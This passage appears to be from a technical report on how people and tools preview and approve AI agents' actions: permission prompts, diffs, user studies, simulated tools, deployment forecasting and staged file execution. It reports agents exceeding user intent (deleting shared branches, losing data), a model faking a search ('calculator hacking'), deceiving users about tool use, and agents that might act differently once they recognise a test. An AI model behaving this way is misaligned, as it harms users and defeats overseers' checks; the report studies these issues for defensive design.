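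Another mode, accept-edits, lets the agent change files in the project folder and run some common file commands there, including deletions, without asking. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review the changes afterwards as a diff. The diff looks the same as in Manual mode, but it shows edits the agent has already made. Auto mode is the current default, so a user who wants to approve each action has to choose Manual.

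### What a diff leaves out

Suppose a company keeps its finished reports in a folder called `/srv/reports`, with temporary files in a subfolder called `cache`. A clean-up script deletes the subfolder every night. On a second server the subfolder has a different name, so the agent proposes this edit:

```
-rm -rf /srv/reports/cache
+target="/srv/reports/$CACHE_NAME"
+rm -rf "$target"
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. The old line always deletes the subfolder `cache`. The two new lines take the subfolder's name from a variable, `CACHE_NAME`, which each server can set differently. The engineer's terminal sets it to "cache", so when the agent tests the script there, the script deletes the same folder as before.

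At night a scheduler runs the script without loading the engineer's settings, so the variable has no value. The shell, the program that executes the script's commands, treats a missing value as empty text. The path becomes `/srv/reports/`, and the script deletes every report the company has.

The diff accurately showed which text would change, but it couldn't show what value the variable would have at night, because that depends on scheduler settings that the edit didn't touch. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask what happens when the variable is empty. Writing `${CACHE_NAME:?}` instead of `$CACHE_NAME` would make the script stop with an error in that case. An experienced reviewer might notice that this safeguard is missing, but a diff highlights only added or removed text.

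A preview of the command can reveal even less. If the agent asks to run `bash cleanup.sh`, the request doesn't show any `rm` command in the script. Claude Code normally won't automatically approve a command that deletes a critical location, such as the user's whole home folder, but this protection depends on recognising the deletion. Anthropic also instructs the auto-mode classifier to judge the contents of any script that the agent writes and then runs. Neither check would help when the scheduler runs the script at night, because the agent is no longer involved.

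### What approval rates can show

A reviewer who thinks about the two lines for long enough can still catch a mistake like this, but people may not do so in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93 percent, and the company described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

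People may approve most proposals because most are good, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But an approval rate can't show whether people catch the bad commands, because it doesn't include how many there were. A user who rejects 30 of 1,000 commands may have seen 30 bad ones and caught them all, or may have approved 50 bad ones and rejected 30 harmless ones as a matter of taste.

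Users can also pay poor attention when most of an agent's proposals are good. If 5 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.5 percent of the time and misses all five. Each harmless command gives the user another reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. Plans come up less often than commands and involve choices the user may already have opinions about. But users can reject a plan without finding a mistake in it. They request changes by choosing "No, keep planning", so many rejections may be requests for a different approach. People who use plan mode may also be unusually interested in reviewing the work.

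Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have reduced the number of prompts they see, either by using the mode that bypasses permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. These users may be careless, or they may be working in an isolated environment where a mistake would do little harm. In either case, the 97 percent covers only the prompts that people still receive.

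### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Measuring reviewers' attention requires knowing which commands are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described to them as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the command had no effect, since only the displayed text had changed.

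The testers believed they were reviewing the command before it ran, so this study comes closest of those here to testing a preview. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, but it might have another cause. Someone who clicks quickly through prompts reaches the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them all. The later group may therefore have contained more fast clickers, unless Anthropic randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. An engineer working on a live database would probably read more carefully, though perhaps not after approving a hundred routine commands.

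The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Of the 116 that it let through, the testers caught 6. Requiring approval from both the classifier and reviewers this inattentive would therefore have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

The result may not carry over to less obvious mistakes. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A user who reads the delete command before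 it runs has an advantage over any classifier, because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade how much harm each had done. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes are likely to be more serious. Anthropic published all of these figures to justify a change to its own product, so it would be useful for an independent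 group to repeat the experiment.

### Supervising an agent as it works

Some systems let a person watch the agent and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on 16 websites they built, each with a different trick to manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight.

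In this simulated supervision, people watched a recording of the agent at work alongside its written plan. They could pause the recording. Skipping the task signalled disapproval, and letting the recording play counted as approval. They therefore judged actions as they appeared to happen, with no separate preview of the result.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their results show a higher avoidance rate in 10 tasks, the same rate of 100 percent in 4 and a lower rate in 2. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so one person can change it by 9 percentage points. Some gains were still large. With the ticked box, 33 percent of people avoided sharing the data when working alone, compared with 80 percent when supervising.

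It's less clear that supervision produced these gains. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor on the same sites, it avoided the trick on 11 of them and stopped to ask the user on the other 5. Supervised runs avoided the trick at least 90 percent of the time on those 11 sites, and 25 to 82 percent of the time on the other 5, depending on the site. If the recordings followed the same pattern, much of the apparent benefit came from the agent's choices. The pauses may also have helped, since people did better on four of the five sites where the agent paused than when they worked alone, and they almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it.

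People also paid attention to less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, and eight described switching back and forth between the written plan and the browser.

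A diff could have a similar effect, because it directs the reviewer to the lines the agent changed. In the clean-up example, the scheduler's settings are like the products that nobody looked at. Tang and colleagues didn't test diffs, though, so this is only an analogy.

People can also approve a sensible plan and still get a wrong result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 employees of a large technology company in each. The first used live runs of Magentic-UI, a research system that lets people edit an agent's plan before it starts, watch it use a browser, take over at any point and approve actions that it can't undo. Participants used it for three set tasks, with these results:

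| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the visitors lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

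These choices came up during the work, so the participants couldn't have found them by reading the original plan. A plan might include a reasonable step like "look up the ticket prices" without specifying what the agent should do if a price is missing. The study doesn't show whether approving the plan helped, because nobody did the tasks without that step, but it does show that a person can take part before and during a run and still accept a wrong result at the end.

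### Checking code after the edit

For code, the most detailed evidence comes from people who saw the edit only after the agent had made it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Several described checking less after the tool had done well a few times, or realizing only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking.

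The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short programming tasks in Python. In each, an agent wrote a function directly into the file, and the programmers could read it, test it, edit it or question the agent before handing it over. Two of the functions were correct, two had a flaw that caused a visible failure in the automatic checks, and two had a silent flaw that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

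The programmers were reviewing code that was already in the file but not yet in use. This resembles accept-edits mode more than a diff shown for approval. They could also run the code, which gave them an advantage over someone reading a diff.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws for which there was a usable result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Silent flaws, out of 71 |
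|---|---|
| The programmer made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| The check addressed a particular risk in the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the flaw | 35 |
| The programmer recognised the flaw | 30 |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people checked the code in ways that were unlikely to reveal anything, such as rerunning the example they were given or asking the agent to check its own work.

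One task shows why the choice of check matters. The function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. It would pass a test with a single £40 charge or one with a cancelled charge. A test with a £40 charge followed by a £40 refund would reveal the flaw, because the function would return £40 instead of zero. The clean-up script is similarly hard to test because it works until someone runs it with an empty variable.

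People who missed a flaw were rarely aware of it. In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmers rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the flaw. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the flaws they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a flaw once found. More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent flaws. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people.

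A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because the 11 cases came from only six people and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. If the effect is real, long runs of good work would make an agent's occasional mistakes harder to catch.

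The programmers fixed 10 of 36 flaws in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Four of every six functions were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a working agent, which should have made the programmers more suspicious than usual. But one said the tasks felt unimportant and so didn't deserve much effort.

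### Judging finished tasks

In their other two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished work, so neither study tests a preview directly. But both test ways of presenting an agent's work to a reviewer, and designers of approval screens have to choose among the same ways.

The second study compared three summaries of web research tasks that an agent had completed: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the explanation and 65 percent with the specification.

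Each summary came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The participants' comments are a better reason to be wary of the flowchart, because those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out one step of a sound sequence badly, just as a sensible plan for the clean-up script can lead to a dangerous line of code. People also found the specification hard to follow without knowing what the agent had done, and they looked at the full record of its actions more often.

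In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with that record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

Overall accuracy was 77.1 percent with the new interface and 72.9 percent with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from wrongly rejecting no correct answers with the new one, compared with two with the ordinary one. Participants also found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

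They also became more confident when they were wrong. For the errors they missed, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, though the size of this increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors in each condition. The ticks are a plausible reason for the increase. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick. Participants may have taken the tick as independent confirmation, much as the operators in the satellite experiment may have trusted a collision check that didn't include the tool holder.

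## Outcomes predicted by a language model: simulated tools and world models

The reviewer of the clean-up script had to work out alone what it would do, because neither a diff nor a permission prompt shows the result of an action. A language model can try to predict the result from a description of the current state and the proposed tool call. Its prediction might be a list of deleted files, an error message or a new web page.

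A model used this way is a world model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey those that write their predictions as text, and define them by one rule:

predicted next state = M(present state, action)

M can be a general language model with suitable instructions, a model trained on records of what followed earlier actions, or a program that a language model has written. For the agent that was about to delete 212 old log files, the state would include the list of files, and the action would be the delete command. M might predict that the command will succeed and free 40 gigabytes. It could warn about the accounting record only if something in its input, such as the file's name, pointed to the accounting program. A language model may fill a gap with a plausible guess that reads like the rest of its prediction, whereas Terraform marks values it can't work out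 as "known after apply".

ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate 311 tools across 144 tasks, according to a comparison in *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026). Researchers could use it to look for risky behaviour in agents without giving the agents real tools. In 2024 another group tested language models as simulators of text games. The survey reports that even the strongest models of the time were unreliable, especially at arithmetic and at changes in the game that the player didn't cause.

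### Who reads the prediction

The agent can use the prediction to revise its plan, a program can use it to allow or block the action, or a person can read it before deciding whether to approve the action. A wrong prediction has different consequences in each case. The agent may still recover when it receives the real result, if the action was reversible. If the model wrongly predicts success, the program allows a bad action without further review. A person may have information the model lacks, such as which files the accountants need, but may also mistake the prediction for a result the computer has checked.

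The simplest gate described in the survey predicts the outcome of one proposed action and lets the agent continue only if it predicts success. Other systems in the survey compare several candidates. In a programming system, a model writes an imaginary test report for each proposed fix, and the system picks the fix with the best report before running any real tests. In another system, called WAC, a judge rates the predicted outcome of each candidate. If none is good enough, the agent gets the judge's reasons and proposes new actions.

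A system called CUWM predicts screenshots by first describing in words how a click would change the screen, then generating a picture of the result. The agent chooses the click whose picture best fits its goal. These pictures could also help a person, who would probably find them easier to judge than a page's code. But a generated page saying "Order confirmed" could look exactly like a real one, so the display would need to clearly label it as generated. As with generated driving video, a convincing picture may also be wrong about the one detail that matters. More generally, an overview from August 2026 argues that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none (*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026)).

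### Gecko: rehearsing tool calls

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator in which an agent can try out its tool calls before using the real tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a folder called `temp` inside the folder `document` and move `report.pdf` into it. Gecko handles the request in five steps:

1. **Check the call.** Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that the call includes every required value and that each value is of the right type. A language model then looks for mistakes that the rules can't express. For example, a tool for looking up share prices may accept any text, but its description asks for a ticker symbol, so "AAPL" is right and "Apple Inc." is wrong. A call that fails either check gets an error message.
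2. **Write a response.** For a valid call, a language model writes what the real tool would probably return, in the format the tool uses.
3. **Update the task state.** The model keeps a short written record of what the calls so far have done. If the record says there are three apples in a shopping cart and a call removes one, the new record says two. Later responses draw on this record, so they are less likely to contradict earlier ones.
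4. **Judge the attempt.** Another call to the model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the final state. If the agent has created `temp` beside `document` instead of inside it, the attempt fails, and the agent learns which items are still missing.
5. **Try again or move on.** The agent can retry up to three times, each time from the original state. When an attempt passes, Gecko adds its plan to the user's request, and an agent carries out the task with the real tools.

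In the fifth step, the agent with the real tools treats the rehearsed plan as guidance and may depart from it. If every rehearsal fails, the agent receives no plan and acts as it would have without Gecko. Gecko helps the agent plan but does not block doubtful actions, so a team that wanted to block them would have to add a rule.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the checks in the first step accepted every correct call and caught every error that broke a fixed rule. They caught 63 to 71 percent of the errors of meaning, depending on the language model. The remaining errors would reach the second step, where the simulator might write a plausible response to a call that the real tool would reject.

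Simulated responses are hard to score directly because several different responses may be reasonable, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the judge could still recognise a successful plan when given simulated responses in place of real ones. With real tools, the judge approved 96.7 percent of the plans that succeeded and rejected 87.5 percent of those that failed. With simulated tools, it approved 91.3 percent of the successful plans and still rejected 87.5 percent of the failed ones.

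Even so, the judge approved one failing plan in eight. The share of approved plans that would fail depends on the agent. GPT-4o completes 61 percent of these tasks by itself, so out of 100 of its plans, the judge would approve about 56 of the 61 that succeed and 5 of the 39 that fail. Roughly one approved plan in 12 would fail. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano completes only 32 percent. If the judge were equally accurate on its plans, more than one approved plan in five would fail.

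### What the rehearsals improved

Zhang and colleagues tested Gecko on two sets of tasks. The Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL) mostly tests whether an agent calls the right tools with the right values. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and has to leave the company's database in the correct state. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Agent | BFCL alone | BFCL with Gecko | τ²-bench alone | τ²-bench with Gecko |
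|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 84.6 | 54.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.0 | 85.2 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 | 85.5 | 87.9 |

In each case the agent's own model also ran the simulation and judged the attempts, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model's advice. However, the scores measure task success and don't show how many harmful calls the rehearsals prevented, which someone using Gecko as a safety measure would need to know.

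The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. On BFCL tasks that run over several exchanges with the user, GPT-4o scored 61.0 percent alone and 72.0 percent with the full system. The score fell to 70.5 percent without the checks on each call, 68.0 percent without the record of the task state, and 61.5 percent without the judge, almost the same as with no rehearsal.

The simulated responses therefore seem to have been of little use without a judge to compare them with the user's request. But the version without a judge also lost most of its chances to retry, because it counted any attempt that made a tool call as a success. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the judge's comments from the value of trying again. Trying again wasn't enough by itself, since having the agent make five attempts and take a majority vote raised the score only to 66.0 percent.

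On the same tasks, the rehearsals increased the text the models processed from about 30,000 to 109,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average number of real tool calls fell from 7.3 to 6.7. Self-Refine, a method that improves an answer over several rounds, needed 16.2 real calls and scored 64.5 percent. On simple BFCL tasks, allowing three retries raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds. A user could easily accept that delay before an irreversible action but might not want it before every file search.

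Zhang and colleagues don't recommend Gecko for tools that depend on hidden or fast-changing data. A simulator can't determine which seats are left on a flight, for example. For τ²-bench, they therefore let the agent use the real tools that only read information and simulated the tools that change something. The agent would look up the real seats, but its booking would be simulated.

This keeps the starting information accurate without risking a real booking. It also creates a problem like the one with Ansible's check mode. If the agent cancels a booking in simulation and then looks up the customer's bookings, the real database will still list it. Gecko would have to correct the result using its own record of the task state.

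### Simulating the whole job in advance

A simulated plan can also leave an agent worse off if the agent has to follow it without adjusting to real results. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents that made a complete plan with simulated tools, then carried it out with real ones. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. The study compared these agents with an ordinary one that made a real call, read the result and chose its next call. Each of the 24 tasks involved tools from two or three services, and another language model scored the work.

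| | Ordinary agent | Six versions with simulated planning |
|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | 46.8 | 31.4–38.5 |
| Accuracy of the values in each call | 31.3 | 40.4–65.9 |
| Calls that ran without failing (%) | 77.7 | 100 |
| Overall score | 36.1 | 30.1–44.8 |

The agents with simulated planning made better calls but completed less of what the user asked for. Ganapavarapu and Patel suggest that the scoring puts too much weight on completing the task and too little on avoiding failed or unnecessary calls. They propose another score, Execution Quality, which is higher when calls succeed and when there are fewer of them. But an agent can do well on it by attempting very little. One version scored a perfect 100 for Execution Quality and had the lowest overall score on the original measures. In a later test with a stronger planner, one version averaged only 1.12 calls per task, too few to use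 two services on most tasks.

The lower task fulfilment may be due to the agents' fixed plans rather than the simulations. Ganapavarapu and Patel's design lets an agent revise its plan when a real call fails, but they left this out of the tests because of the cost. The ordinary agent could respond to every real result, while the others had to follow a plan based on simulated results. If a simulated search returned an invented product number, for example, a later call might use that number in a valid request for the wrong product. Gecko's agent could correct such a mistake because it still chose its real calls one at a time.

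The type of world model also mattered less than one might expect. The researchers tried three, and the one trained for simulated MCP environments was less useful in most combinations than the general-purpose language models, although it was also much smaller.

### How accurate the predictions are

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the real history of an interaction and the next action, and counted how often each model wrote exactly what the environment returned. They gave the general models instructions and three examples, and trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows the percentage of exact predictions for the general model that did best in most of the environments and for one of the trained models.

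| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text games (TextWorld) | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Shopping site (WebShop) | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| Responses from software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The advantage of training is still striking because the trained model is far smaller than Claude. The highest scores also come from the easiest conditions. In the household and science environments, the world model started with a full description of the scene, including things the agent couldn't see. Someone simulating a company's server would rarely have such a complete description.

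The last row is the closest to an agent's tool calls, and the zero needs some explanation. Tools often return long passages of text, and a prediction can be useful without matching every word. The researchers therefore also measured word overlap with a score called F1, which combines the share of predicted words that appear in the real response with the share of real words that appear in the prediction. The general models reached at most 14 percent, while the trained model reached 79. (The paper's text describes the trained model's 49 percent as an F1 score, but its table of results lists it as exact matches.)

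Exact matching can be too strict, but word overlap can give a high score to a prediction with a serious error. Suppose a tool returns "The payment of £40 to Northgate Supplies has not been sent", and the model predicts the same sentence without "not". All ten predicted words appear in the real response, which has eleven, so the F1 score is 95 percent. An agent that relied on the prediction would report a payment that never happened. The survey describes a training method designed to address this problem, which rewards a prediction for leading an agent to the same next action as the real result would.

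Accuracy also depends on suitable training records. The trained models learned tool responses from 160,000 examples, which nobody is likely to have for a tool written last month. Gecko needs only a tool's description, so its researchers could simulate all 8,578 tools in BFCL, but its responses are educated guesses.

At the other extreme, Li, Choe and colleagues wrote ordinary programs to imitate Gmail, Slack and three other services for their tests of agents. Each program keeps its data in a database, so a message that an agent deletes no longer appears in later searches. The team compared the programs' responses with ones recorded from real accounts and found 11 recurring kinds of bug and 65 quirks of the real services. The programs give the same answer every time, and their mistakes are easier to find and fix, but somebody has to write and maintain one for each service.

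### How errors grow over several steps

When a world model simulates several actions in a row, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (October 2026) identifies this as the basic weakness of predicting one step at a time. If the model wrongly predicts that a folder exists, it may then predict that the agent copied ten files there.

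A rough calculation shows how quickly errors could compound. If each prediction has a 79 percent chance of being exactly right, as with the trained model on the shopping site, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is 0.79⁵, or about 31 percent. At 98.6 percent per step, it is about 93 percent.

Many errors are harmless, however, so a simulation can contain several and still lead to a good plan. *From Word to World* tested this by having agents complete tasks inside the trained world model and then repeating the same actions in the real environment. The paper divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. The average ratio for seven agents was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments, 0.92 for text games and 0.67 for the shopping site. On the shopping site, actions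 rehearsed in simulation therefore succeeded about a third less often than the agents' direct attempts.

The results also varied between agents that used the same world model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 both completed every text game in simulation. When the researchers repeated the agents' actions in the real games, GPT-5's completed every game again, but GPT-4o mini's completed only 69 percent. GPT-4o mini may have found actions that were rare in the training records and worked only in the simulation. A team that changes its agent should therefore test the preview again, even if the simulator stays the same.

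World models written as programs can also drift from the real environment. *PatchWorld* (2026) tested several of them across seven environments, feeding each prediction back in as the next observation. For the simplest version of its own method, word overlap with the real observations fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.40 after five. A more elaborate version still scored 0.58 after five steps. Both versions keep a structured record of the environment's estimated state, separate from the wording of each prediction, so small wording errors do less damage.

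There are two obvious ways to limit the growth of errors. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling* has its model predict the changes from a whole series of actions at once, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own earlier predictions being correct. The other way is for the agent to return to the real environment more often. Zhang and colleagues point out that on tasks with several exchanges, Gecko's agent uses the real tools at the end of each exchange, so the next rehearsal starts from the true state. This is like a robot operator pausing to let the video catch up, but the agent can do it only if the actions so far were safe to carry out.

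### Making simulated responses realistic

OpenAI has used simulation to preview a new model's behavior instead of a single action. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted how often the new model misbehaved, for example by deceiving the user about its use of a tool. After the release, the team could compare this forecast with the model's actual behavior.

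Tools make this difficult. If the old conversation involved editing a program, the new model may ask to read a file or run a test that the old one didn't. The team can't give an unreleased model access to live systems, since it might do the very damage they want to predict. They therefore used a language model to write the tool responses. They tested it on about 120,000 recorded jobs in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

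- **The original record.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same response, including any network failure at the time.
- **The code as it was.** The simulator has a copy of the project from the right date and can run commands on it that don't need outside systems.
- **Past responses.** It can search a database of earlier tool calls from other conversations to see what a particular tool usually returns.
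- **Read-only access.** It can look things up on network services but can't change them.

To test realism, the researchers showed another language model two versions of how a job continued, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation was produced without the extra help, the model mistook it for the real version only 11.6 percent of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

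This is a large improvement, but a simulated response can be hard to tell from a real one and still be wrong. Simulated output could show all 214 tests passing when one would really have failed, and a reader without access to the code would have no reason to doubt either version. The team had also adjusted the instructions over eight rounds, for both the simulator and the model that judged it, so a different judge might find clues that this one missed.

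A simulator previewing a new action could use most of the same help: a current copy of the project, past responses and read-only access. It couldn't have the original record, because nobody has done the job yet. The more an agent departs from earlier work, the more the simulator has to guess.

### How well the forecasts matched

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts on ChatGPT conversations, not on the Codex jobs, so the results don't show how accurate the improved tool simulator is. They compared forecasts for three releases of GPT-5 models with the rates of misbehaviour after each release. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covered became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the prompts. On average, the simulation's estimates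 of the rates were wrong by a factor of about 1.75.

For GPT-5.4, the team also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and a statistical test found no overall advantage over the simpler forecast. The simulation did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8.

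The largest error involved what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

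The method is also poorly suited to rare disasters. An event that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

### An agent that recognises the simulation

Unlike a simulated robot arm, whose motion is computed from equations, a language model may behave differently if the text it reads suggests that its surroundings are simulated. An agent might decline to delete a database during a rehearsal that looks like a safety test, then delete it during ordinary work. The preview would be wrong even if the simulator had predicted every tool response perfectly.

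Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking it to classify complete records. It labeled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that, so at most about 14 percent.

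A model that can spot a test when asked may not be thinking about it while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested. They found these in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the records from tests designed to reveal deception or cheating. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones. When such remarks appeared, they were more likely to affect the model's decisions in the tests than in the simulated conversations.

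Starting from real conversations evidently removes most of the clues that it's a test. But these figures come from single replies in ChatGPT, and a long job with simulated tools has many more chances to look wrong. A file might change size between two readings, or a server's response might be in a slightly unusual format. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is also weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one, since future models may reason less openly, as Williams and colleagues warn.

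The problem is most serious when an agent rehearses a whole job and then chooses its actions again with the real tools, as in Gecko. If the system instead runs exactly the calls that passed the rehearsal, the agent can't behave differently, but it also can't adjust to an unexpected result. A gate that checks one action at a time avoids much of the problem because the agent proposes each action while working with the real system. The gate then only has to predict what the server will do, not what the agent would choose.

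## Running actions on a copy before making them real: staged execution and commit

A simulated response can be wrong even when the real command would be easy to run. Staged execution lets the agent run its commands on a copy of the files or data, while the system holds back emails and other external effects. A person or a program inspects the result, then either commits the changes, which makes them real, or discards them.

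### Holding back changes to files

The simplest version of staged execution covers only files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 40 percent of the cases where the outcome was known, some or all of the data was permanently lost.

Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS applies the edit to a copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps the original. Later commands therefore run on the results of earlier ones, unlike in Ansible's check mode. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to commit the changes. The agent can't commit them itself, but it sees a similar list after each command and can return to an earlier state.

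Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one, a script copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The changes remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but no users took part in this test. A user might have accepted the deletion for the same reason the agent did. The projects were tiny, with at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

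On 112 routine tasks, users would have had to respond to 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 with Claude Code alone. The number is lower because YoloFS lets the agent change project files freely and leaves the review until the end.

A staged run shows only what happened in that run. With the faulty clean-up script, for example, the list would show the danger to the company's reports only if the agent ran the script on the copy with the scheduler's settings.

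### Treating a whole task as one transaction

Many jobs involve both changing files and sending messages. Suppose a company is retiring a price plan and asks an agent to move the remaining customers to a new one and email them about the change. The customer table is a file with 5,000 rows. The agent changes the plan in 230 of them and writes 200 emails.

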